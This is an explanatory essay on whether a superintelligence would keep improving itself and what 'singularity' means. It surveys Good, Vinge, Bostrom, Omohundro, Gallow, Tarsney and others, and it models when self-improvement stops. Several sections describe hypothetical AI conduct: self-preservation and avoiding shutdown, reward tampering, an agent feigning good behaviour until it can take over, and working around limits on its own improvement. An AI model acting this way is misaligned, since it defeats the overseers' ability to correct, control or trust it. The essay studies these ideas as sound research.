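# Would a superintelligence keep improving itself, and does "singularity" mean anything beyond human level?

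## What do self-improvement, superintelligence and singularity mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself when it makes itself better at learning, reasoning, predicting and planning, or builds a successor that is better at them. The gain may come from better methods, more speed or more hardware. A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all areas of thought. Since the late 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued that self-improvement could take machines to that level and well past it. Many of them call this "the singularity".

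Self-improvement is recursive when each gain makes the system better at producing the next one, which is a much stronger condition than just getting better. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain the difference with a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is a computer virus that rewrites its own code without getting better at anything. A program that searches for better neural-network designs is in between. It raises performance, but it works within a fixed method and its gains shrink. The highest level is a system that improves its own ability to improve.

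### Good's argument

The classic case for expecting machines to reach the top of that scale comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made it in two sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
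2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person does.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. A better designer than people can design a better machine than that one, which is to say better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, so the reasoning applies to it as well, and to whatever it builds.

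Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. He thought the first machine to far surpass humans would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good went straight from the third step to "even better machines", but the fourth step holds only if a better design exists and a somewhat better designer can find it. The argument also doesn't imply any particular pace. All five steps would hold if each machine were only slightly better than the one that designed it and each improvement took ten years, but that would be too slow to call an explosion.

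A machine may not need to beat people at everything to start an intelligence explosion. Stafforini's *Irving John Good* quotes a 1959 report in which Good said that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design a better one, and the explosion starts there. On this version, the machine needs to be good at designing machines, but it could still be bad at other things, such as writing novels.

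The British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden argued on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Good offered no evidence for this guess about how capacity grows with hardware.

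A machine that could design a better one might choose not to. Good knew of a science-fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. Good (1962) considered a selfish machine that might not wish to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He gave the same answer in 1965, writing that the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This addresses a machine that minds being replaced, but not one that has no wish to be smarter.

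Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip technology, and the production of more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because each cycle means training a new model, while each cycle of the chip-production loop means building new factories. An intelligence explosion might need only the software loop, or chip technology as well, or all three, and how fast it could go depends heavily on which loops it needs.

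### Where the word "singularity" comes from

The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper, and at first it had nothing to do with machine minds. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article published the year after the mathematician's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between the two about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam did not record which of them said what. The sentence directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science, so the tone was not especially triumphant. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. It is hard to tell from one sentence whether Ulam meant the technical term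 or just used a familiar phrase.

The modern use comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge meant the creation of greater-than-human minds through computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. By analogy, minds that ran such trials much faster still would be as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast is still open. Good had forecast that an ultraintelligent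 machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was.

Vinge was not consistent about what the singularity is. He called superhuman intelligence its "essence", but a few pages later he said the essence was an "intellectual runaway". Elsewhere he described the singularity as a point at which people must discard their old models, and he wrote that fellow science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". These are three different things, and later writers have had to distinguish them.

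The best-known attempt to sort out these meanings is by Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, who divided singularity talk into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The school of accelerating change holds that technology speeds up its own progress; its strong claim is that this progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. The event horizon school, Vinge's, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange; its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. (Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", though Ulam's report is 35 years older.) The intelligence explosion school is Good's and Yudkowsky's own. The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, forecasting the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts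 both other schools. The event horizon school holds that such a future is unpredictable, and the explosion school expects progress to outpace the old trend.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity", including a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis brought on by complexity, and the moment when accelerating progress begins to slow. Its three main groups match Yudkowsky's schools. Accelerating change is less relevant to machines that improve themselves, because it doesn't require a mind smarter than a human one. A rarer meaning on the list, progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, is more relevant because some models of self-improvement produce this result.

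### Three senses of the word

A *prediction horizon* is the point beyond which an observer can no longer foresee what smarter minds will do. In Yudkowsky's example, you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. The horizon is a limit on the observer's knowledge, so it lies further off for a stronger player.

An *intelligence explosion* is a process in the machines themselves, in which each improvement helps produce the next. For example, people with computer links in their brains might use their added intelligence to design better links, whose users would then design the next generation. Yudkowsky compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, because it depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in total, counting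 the first, and then the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. An explosion need not go on forever, and Yudkowsky expects it to end eventually at physical limits.

A *mathematical singularity* is a point in time at which a measured quantity would become infinite. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. It is now late 2026 and the population is still finite; forecasters expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The curve had described past growth fairly well but then stopped applying. Sandberg doubts that many people believe in literally infinite progress, and complains that critics treat the mathematical sense as the only one and dismiss the whole subject as physically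 impossible.

None of the three senses of "singularity" implies the others. A single superintelligence that never improved itself would still create a prediction horizon, without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could carry machines a thousand times past the human level and then stop at a ceiling, without any quantity becoming infinite. Von Foerster's curve reached infinity without involving intelligent machines.

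Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, avoids the word "singularity" because, he says, people have used it confusedly in many senses and it has picked up an "aura of techno-utopian connotations". He writes of an intelligence explosion instead. Thorstad, a critic of the idea, keeps the word but defines it more precisely. A singularity hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history. In the version Thorstad attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines. With this definition, one can dispute the claim about growth without first settling what the future would look like afterwards.

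### Superintelligence and its three forms

Most writers now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "superintelligence" instead of Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, quotes the usual definition of a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Wilks (2019), who is sceptical of Bostrom's whole approach, quotes another wording that compares it with "the best current human minds". That is a higher bar, since outdoing the best physicists at physics is much harder than outdoing a typical person. Wilks explains that the definition mentions many domains because computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Some critics object that both wordings measure the machine against people.

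Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Vinge imagined a captive mind that thinks a million times faster than its jailers, so that one second for them gives it eleven and a half days of thinking time. He called this "weak superhumanity" and was not greatly impressed by it. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight if somebody ran a dog's mind at very high speed.

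A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. The wiki entry *Collective superintelligence* uses Bostrom's standard that the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Companies and universities loosely fit the description of minds working together, but they don't meet that standard. A collective superintelligence suits work that divides into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that existing collectives tend to be slow compared with the people in them.

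A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual analogy for this difference is the gap in intelligence between people and other animals.

Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence can do different things directly but could eventually do the same things, because each could build the others. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. If he is right, we can infer little about how far superintelligence can go from the form in which it first arrives. But no amount of time would let Vinge's dog design a human mind, so Bostrom's claim depends on human-level thinking having already passed some threshold that dogs have not.

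### Late 2026, and two questions

As of December 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems, and evaluators have begun to measure how much this speeds up progress. People and companies still set the goals, pay for the hardware, and decide what to train and release. Zhang and colleagues describe laboratories investing heavily in systems that refine their own prompts, tools, memory and sometimes internal parameters. One research system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites the code that directs its own work, but it still relies on tests and standards that people made. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top of Yampolskiy's scale. That judgment applies to single systems acting alone. A company whose current model helps its staff build a better model sooner already has something like recursive self-improvement,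 although people still do part of the work.

Suppose people are no longer part of that loop and the system in it is far smarter than they are. Would it keep increasing its own cognitive ability, or would it stop by choice, out of caution or because it reached a limit? And does "singularity" describe anything about such a system, or only the moment when machines surpass us?

Answering either question doesn't settle the other. A system might improve itself through a hundred generations even though the only horizon anyone had defined was the human one, which it crossed at the start. A system that stopped improving just above our level would still be unpredictable to us, so answering no to the first question also leaves the second open. If each version of a system were as unable to foresee its successor as we are to foresee a superintelligence, "singularity" would mean something at every level,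 but the system might have a good reason not to build the successor.

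## Why might a system with any goal want to become smarter?

A system could want to be smarter without valuing intelligence for its own sake. What a system wants for its own sake is its *final goal*, and what it wants only because it helps is an *instrumental goal*. The usual argument that self-improvement has no natural stopping point treats cognitive capacity as an instrumental goal. More capacity would be useful to a system that wants to cure diseases, and also to one that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

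1. More cognitive capacity helps with almost any final goal.
2. A capable system sees this and can act on it.
3. The help doesn't end at the human level or at any other finite level.
4. So the system goes on improving itself until the next improvement would cost more than it is worth, or until no further improvement is possible.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking AI systems of any design will have a drive to improve themselves. He defined a drive as a tendency that is present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Systems have this drive because the benefits of self-improvement last. A chess program that finds a faster way to search positions will play better in every later game, so a one-time effort gives it what Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, called "better performance forever".

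The second premise gets more plausible as systems get smarter. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals. Designers might try to block self-improvement by denying a system access to its own code, or by making it averse to changing that code. Omohundro expects neither to work, because the system could build a second program to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software and modify only that. But these workarounds only defeat a narrow aversion, and a system averse to becoming smarter by any route would have no reason to look for one.

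The third premise might mean that no single level of capacity is enough for every goal, which is hard to deny. A small program can play perfect noughts and crosses, perfect chess would take far more capacity, and nobody knows of a level at which a mathematician would run out of theorems to prove. The premise might instead mean that more capacity always helps, whatever the goal. This is false for noughts and crosses, and may also be false for any system that can fully satisfy its goal. The argument works only if more capacity keeps helping the particular system in question, so it works best for systems with open-ended goals.

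Even if all three premises hold, they don't show that a system would keep improving itself forever. Omohundro uses "forever" for how long one improvement benefits the system, not for how many improvements it will make. Suppose the first upgrade is worth 64 units to a system, each later one is worth half as much as the one before, and every upgrade uses resources worth 3 units. The system makes five upgrades, worth 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4, and turns down the sixth because it is worth only 2. If the resources needed also halve each time, the system never has this reason to stop. It could then improve itself without end, but the total benefit would stay below 128, twice what the first upgrade gave it.

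### When more intelligence isn't worth having

Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to be an instrumental goal for "many types of intelligent agent", but not all. An agent that can rely on good expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Knowledge and intelligence also take time, effort, storage and processing to acquire and run, so an agent might prefer to have less of them. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

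An agent might also have reason to avoid learning more or becoming smarter if its final goals include not knowing certain things, if it needs others to trust its commitments, or if it wants to please those who have views about what it should know. For example, a system whose trading partners trust it because it is too simple to cheat them could lose their business by getting smarter.

Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how far a system would go in correcting its own irrationality. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, burning fuel without ever being better off. Other agents can exploit flaws like this by offering a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro concludes that a self-improving system would try to remove every such flaw, including those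 nobody exploits yet, as long as this didn't take too many resources. Bostrom sees no general reason for that. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or simply refuses to bet, loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

Bostrom thinks an agent would value enhancement very highly if it had fairly unbounded goals and was in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage and shape the whole future according to its preferences. This case is the most relevant to a superintelligence improving itself, but it depends on the agent's goals and how far ahead of everyone else it is.

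### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Critics of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental ones, accept that greater intelligence would often be useful but question whether an agent would therefore pursue it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's aims but isn't worth the time it would take to become one. Likewise, a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to enhance its mind, because that would delay the milk.

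Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia. These numbers are independent of each other, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, such as becoming smarter and staying the same, Sia's desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other.

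When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, it has a small bias towards those that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is the sum of the numbers for all the worlds it might lead to, each multiplied by its probability p. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about the act's expected utility has standard deviation σ√(Σp²). This is σ for an act certain to lead to one world, and σ/2 for an act that might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. An act with a larger standard deviation is more likely to turn out best, and also more likely to turn out worst, so Sia is more likely to choose it. In an example of Gallow's with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Sia can't easily foresee what it would choose after becoming smarter, so if anything this bias counts against enhancement.

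Gallow finds two more biases when one choice leads to another. Sia tends to keep its present desires, and it tends to prefer choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others that look equally promising. The first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so Sia usually waits. Becoming smarter could also open up options, and when it does, the second bias would favour it. But the same bias makes a randomly drawn Sia likely to play Russian roulette if surviving a round brings another choice and playing safe ends the game.

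The even odds in Gallow's basic result depend heavily on how the model represents goals and decisions. The result is about a one-off choice, which leaves out the later decisions where enhancement mainly helps. The model also lets Sia care about how it gets its results as much as about the results themselves. If a system values a million digits of pi from its old algorithm quite independently of a million digits from a better one, then calculating pi isn't its goal in any ordinary sense. Gallow defends this feature by saying that real agents can care about such things, and that Sia might prefer not to interrupt its calculations. That is possible, but it makes the result more about systems with arbitrary preferences over everything than about systems that want some particular outcome.

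Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers Gallow and Thorstad with a model that includes later decisions. The model's agent has random goals and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Positions are compared by the range of probabilities the agent could bring about for the final outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk to reach it.

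Tarsney applies this to improvements that let an agent get more information from the evidence it already has. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes and the agent can't tell which, so its chance of finding it is 50%. If an improvement lets it read the clues correctly 80% of the time, its chance rises to 80%. If the improvement is useless, the chance stays at 50% rather than falling, because the agent can always ignore the clues. The example illustrates a 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for such an agent. I. J. Good, who proved it, also predicted the intelligence explosion.

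The theorem is about free information, and Tarsney grants that information is almost never free. Most real choices also close off some possibilities while opening others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first option, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. A system choosing between a better planner and better protection against disasters might face a choice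 like this, and we couldn't predict its decision just from knowing that it has goals.

Tarsney thinks convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, so that they could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so even agents with very different goals would be tempted to seek it, unless they were already doing very well or would have to give up a lot to try. The first superintelligence, as Bostrom describes it, would be in roughly this position. The argument supports much weaker predictions about an agent living among many others of similar strength, because it would lack that chance.

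In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims: that power is useful to agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people would find more money useful, but they wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor. A system with several goals might likewise accept easy upgrades but refuse one that harmed something it cared about. But Thorstad mainly disputes the claim about catastrophe, and a system could improve itself without causing one, for example by finding better algorithms that made it a thousand times more capable on hardware it already had.

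Thorstad also criticises a well-known mathematical argument for power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that when an environment has certain symmetries, the best strategies for most reward functions tend to keep options open. An agent that is switched off is stuck in one state, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make such agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or the number of available states tells us little about what an intelligent agent would do. Similarly, the extra options that come with being smarter give a system no reason to become smarter if it has no use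 for them.

We also can't infer a real system's goals from results about "most" goals. Thorstad notes that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged, and that training doesn't pick values at random. Tarsney agrees that the model doesn't show that real AI systems will have random goals. So the critics don't refute the first premise as a claim about what would help a system. Using it to predict what a system will actually do is much less certain, and requires information about the system's goals, the resources the next upgrade would take and what else the system could do.

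### Competition

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives a reason to expect growing capacity even if no agent wants it as a means to its goals. He holds that among many agents, those that gather computing resources spread and the others disappear, whatever each of them wanted at first. Suppose 1% of a population of equal-sized agents reinvest everything and double their computing power every year, while the other 99% stay the same size. After ten years, the 1% hold about 91% of all the computing power.

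In this example the contented agents become a small minority. They would disappear only if resources were so scarce that one agent's growth took away what another needed to survive. Competition also favours whatever helps an agent spread, which may not be better thinking. The sea squirt, for example, had competitors throughout its evolution and still eats part of its brain. Similarly, an agent that used all its new hardware to run copies of itself might spread faster than one that used it to redesign its mind.

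If thinking better helps agents win, competition can keep raising the level they need. An agent twice as capable as its rivals today will fall behind if they triple their capability and it doesn't improve. But Omohundro observes that markets and evolution only push agents to fix weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now. If every agent stopped improving at the same level, this pressure would not make them start again.

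Hutter's argument doesn't apply to a system without rivals, because selection needs a population whose members vary. It could apply again if the system made many copies of itself, and their goals drifted apart and they competed for hardware. Rivals might also exist far away or appear later, but a system that prepared for them would be acting on foresight, so this would be another case of the instrumental argument, with defence as the goal.

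A singleton, in Bostrom's terms, is a superintelligence with no significant rivals that can settle global policy by itself. He argues that it could want more computing power than it needs to run its own mind, even without the motives of status and rivalry that often lead people to accumulate wealth. Even a singleton that cared only about its home planet could use computers elsewhere to work out better ways of running the planet, and could keep strengthening its defences. If resources kept getting easier to obtain, the expansion might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. A system that only wanted to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check its count, if it had no better use for them. Caring less about the distant future wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion either, because the system would discount the future effort along with the future benefits.

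These examples are about resources and technology, but extra computing power can also raise cognitive capacity, so much of the reasoning also applies to becoming smarter. Bostrom also lists reasons for a singleton to leave a technology undeveloped. It may have no use for the technology, or the technology may require too many resources, threaten the singleton's internal stability, or conflict with a final value or an earlier commitment. A singleton also faces no arms race, so it could spend a thousand years checking its next upgrade without being overtaken.

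## When would a system choose to stop improving?

A system can't use the same hour of computing both to improve itself and to do its task. Suppose it has R = 100 units of resource. It spends x units on improving itself and the other 100 − x on its task, and each unit of improvement adds a fixed amount *a* to its productivity. Its output is

(100 − x)(1 + ax).

With a = 0.05, a system that never improves produces 100. If it spends 40 units on improvement, it has 60 left but is three times as productive, so it produces 180, the most it can. Spending 50 units gives 50 × 3.5 = 175, and spending all 100 gives nothing. With a = 0.01, the best choice is not to improve at all. Spending 40 units would then give 60 × 1.4 = 84, less than the 100 it would produce without improving.

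In general, output is highest at x = R/2 − 1/(2a), or at x = 0 if that value is negative. So improvement is worthwhile only if *a* is greater than 1/R, and even a system that improves very easily spends less than half its resources on improvement.

A system with more resources should spend more of them on improving itself before it stops. With R = 1,000 and a = 0.01, the system that had no reason to improve should now spend 450 units on improvement, and it produces 3,025 instead of 1,000. A longer time horizon has the same effect, because improvements last. If the system gets 100 units a year for ten years, it should improve itself for the first four and a half years and then work.

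The formula leaves out recursion, because every unit of improvement adds the same amount. If the gains compound at 5% per unit, output becomes (R − x)e^(0.05x), which peaks when 20 units are left for the task, however large R is. With 100 units, the system spends 80 on improvement and produces about 1,090. With 1,000 units, it spends 980 on improvement. Any extra time goes into improvement, so a system with no deadline would never start work. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) calls this the "optimization trap", in which the expected gains from improvement are so large that the system never returns to its original problem.

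A system that values earlier output more than later output has a reason to stop improving and start work. Suppose it has to choose between the two, and discounts later output at 10% a year. It does best to keep improving while this raises its productivity by more than 10% a year, and to start work when the gains fall below that. Competition can drive improvement, but it can also cut it short. Turchin suggests that a system racing against one that doesn't stop to improve itself may settle for a few quick, predictable upgrades.

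### Goals that can be satisfied

A system that only wants to make ten paperclips needs very little intelligence, and seems to have no use for more once it has made them. The usual reply is that it can't be certain it has succeeded, like the system that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. If it is 99.9% sure and a better mind would make it 99.99% sure, it has a reason to improve, and a little doubt will still remain afterwards. Turchin, who credits Yudkowsky with the idea, lists a demand for 100% certainty among the ways a harmless goal could lead to self-improvement. A system might also improve itself because it decides that it is too weak for its task, or that people may switch it off before it finishes.

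The reply about certainty depends on three assumptions. First, the system must want the highest possible probability of success. If it only wants to be 99% sure, it already is, and even a slight preference for using less energy would make it stop. Second, more intelligence must be able to reduce the remaining doubt. This may be impossible if the doubt comes from a lost record or a broken sensor that nobody can replace. Third, the system must have no better use for the resources, which is an easy condition to meet if it cares only about ten paperclips.

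The upgrade must also be safe enough. Turchin gives a rule for an AI that is trying to take over the world, but it applies to any all-or-nothing goal. The system should not improve itself if its chance of success without the upgrade is higher than its chance of success after the upgrade multiplied by its chance of surviving the upgrade. For example, a system with a 60% chance of success should not take an upgrade that would raise that chance to 90% if it has only a 60% chance of surviving the upgrade, because 0.9 × 0.6 is 54%.

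This rule weakens the reply in the case of the paperclip maker. Once the system is 99.9% certain, perfect certainty would add only a tenth of a percentage point, so it should refuse any upgrade that has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the result, for example by giving it a new goal that leads it to melt the paperclips down. Each upgrade has to be safer as the system becomes more certain, so a system that wants certainty will eventually stop unless it can make upgrades safer as fast as its doubt shrinks.

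A small change in a system's goal can remove the stopping point. The goal "have ten paperclips on the table at noon on Friday" ends once that time passes. If the goal is instead to keep ten paperclips in existence, it never ends, and the system would have to plan for rust, thieves and eventually the death of the Sun.

### Tampering with the reward

Developers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well. A system whose goal is the reward itself could try to set the number directly. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a simple version in which an agent moves around a grid. One tile lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10^16,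 which is far more than it can get by doing the intended task.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considers four agents with access to a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. The agents are modelled on Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. The reward-seeking agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step. The goal-seeking agent shows itself the observations that would mean success, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a predictable sequence. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

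The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. Let p be the probability that it exists, and let r be the average reward for honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes that honest work earns the full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once p is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

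Reward hacking could end self-improvement, because an agent that already gets the maximum reward at every step can't get more by becoming smarter. Turchin expects that a system that hacked its reward would probably halt. But an agent that maximizes its total reward over a long future would lose reward if somebody switched it off. In a second version of their model, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and argue that the ideal reward-seeker then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

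*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to people. The best policy for such an agent includes preventing humans from ever turning off its computer or undoing the tampering. Humans might do either if they discovered the tampering, so the agent would have to behave well until it had a workable plan for taking over. Such a plan could require far more cognitive capacity than the tampering did, so the agent might keep improving itself for a long time before taking over.

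It is less clear whether a tampering agent would need a better mind after that. In Ring and Orseau's model, surviving means keeping the original code, so an upgrade that rewrote the code would count as dying. Their argument also covers only a special case in which the agent's program can be either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, so no smarter version is available. The survival agent does benefit from learning about dangers, but it may stop exploring. If one action deletes its program for a moment, the agent will eventually stop trying that action and won't find out if it later becomes harmless. An agent like this might build strong defences without improving its own mind.

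The agent's exact goal also matters. If it wants its reward counter to show the highest value the counter can hold, it can finish, but if it wants the number to be as large as possible, it could keep adding memory to store more digits.

Some systems might have no reason to tamper with their reward. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants the room to be clean, and understands that the delusion box only changes what it sees, gains nothing by using the box. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard's shorter *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. *Reward Tampering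 Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also describes designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper, including the incentive to influence the human feedback that trains the reward. If such designs work, reward tampering would stop improvement only in systems that want the reward signal more than what it measures.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A system might also stop for a while because its resources will be worth more later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations may be doing this now, which would explain why we don't see any. They call it aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

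The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This minimum is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures by calculating reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled almost to its final temperature, roughly 10^30 times lower, and the same energy would then allow about 10^30 times as many erasures. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy, could power more computation in the far future than the whole observable universe could today, so a civilisation with a modest goal could wait without expanding into space.

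Waiting makes sense only for a civilisation that discounts the future very little and can protect its resources in the meantime. A mind that can pause itself wouldn't experience the delay, though, and it would have a reason to wake up because the universe eventually stops getting colder. If the universe kept cooling at the same rate forever, it would always be better to wait a little longer. The civilisation would then never use its resources, much as a system in the optimization trap would never stop improving itself.

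Even if the argument is right, it gives a system little reason to stop improving early. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the waiting civilisations have developed their technology as far as it can go, and think a million years should be enough for that. A system that hasn't reached that point could do the research before it waits. If this took a millionth of its energy, it would lose only about a millionth of its later computation, and it might learn a much better way to use the remaining energy.

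The physics is also in dispute. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that computation uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from equilibrium, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error no matter when it is used. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that the disorder must go into the background radiation, where erasure takes less energy as the radiation cools, but today's universe has many other places to put it. For example, an engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power erasures until the temperatures are equal, and the total number of erasures doesn't depend on how cold the rest of the universe is.

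According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilisation gains nothing by waiting until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference in temperature and other imbalance within that matter. Only then does a colder background help. If the leftover matter has temperature T_R and the background has temperature T, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T).

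This is about 6.7 when the background is ten times colder than the matter, and about 94 when it is a hundred times colder. A civilisation that keeps using up each small temperature difference as it appears gains almost nothing from the later cooling, so waiting is worthwhile at this stage. But a civilisation could also enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as a new store. A cooling universe is therefore one more reason to take control of as much matter as possible, which is nearly the opposite of staying inactive. Bennett and colleagues add that the remaining reason to wait may disappear in a more realistic model of the universe.

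The lack of visible aliens isn't strong evidence that advanced civilizations are waiting either, because there may be no aliens. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that, once we properly account for the scientific uncertainties, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe.

### Limits set by people

Designers could try to build a stopping point into a system's goals. Suppose they allow the system in the first example, with a = 0.05, to spend at most 10 units on improvement. It then produces 90 × 1.5 = 135 units instead of 180. A loophole would let it produce 45 more units, so the limit holds only if the system values obeying the limit for its own sake more than it values those units. To prevent an intelligence explosion, such a limit would have to work in every system that could start one, or the systems that accepted it would have to be able to stop the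 others.

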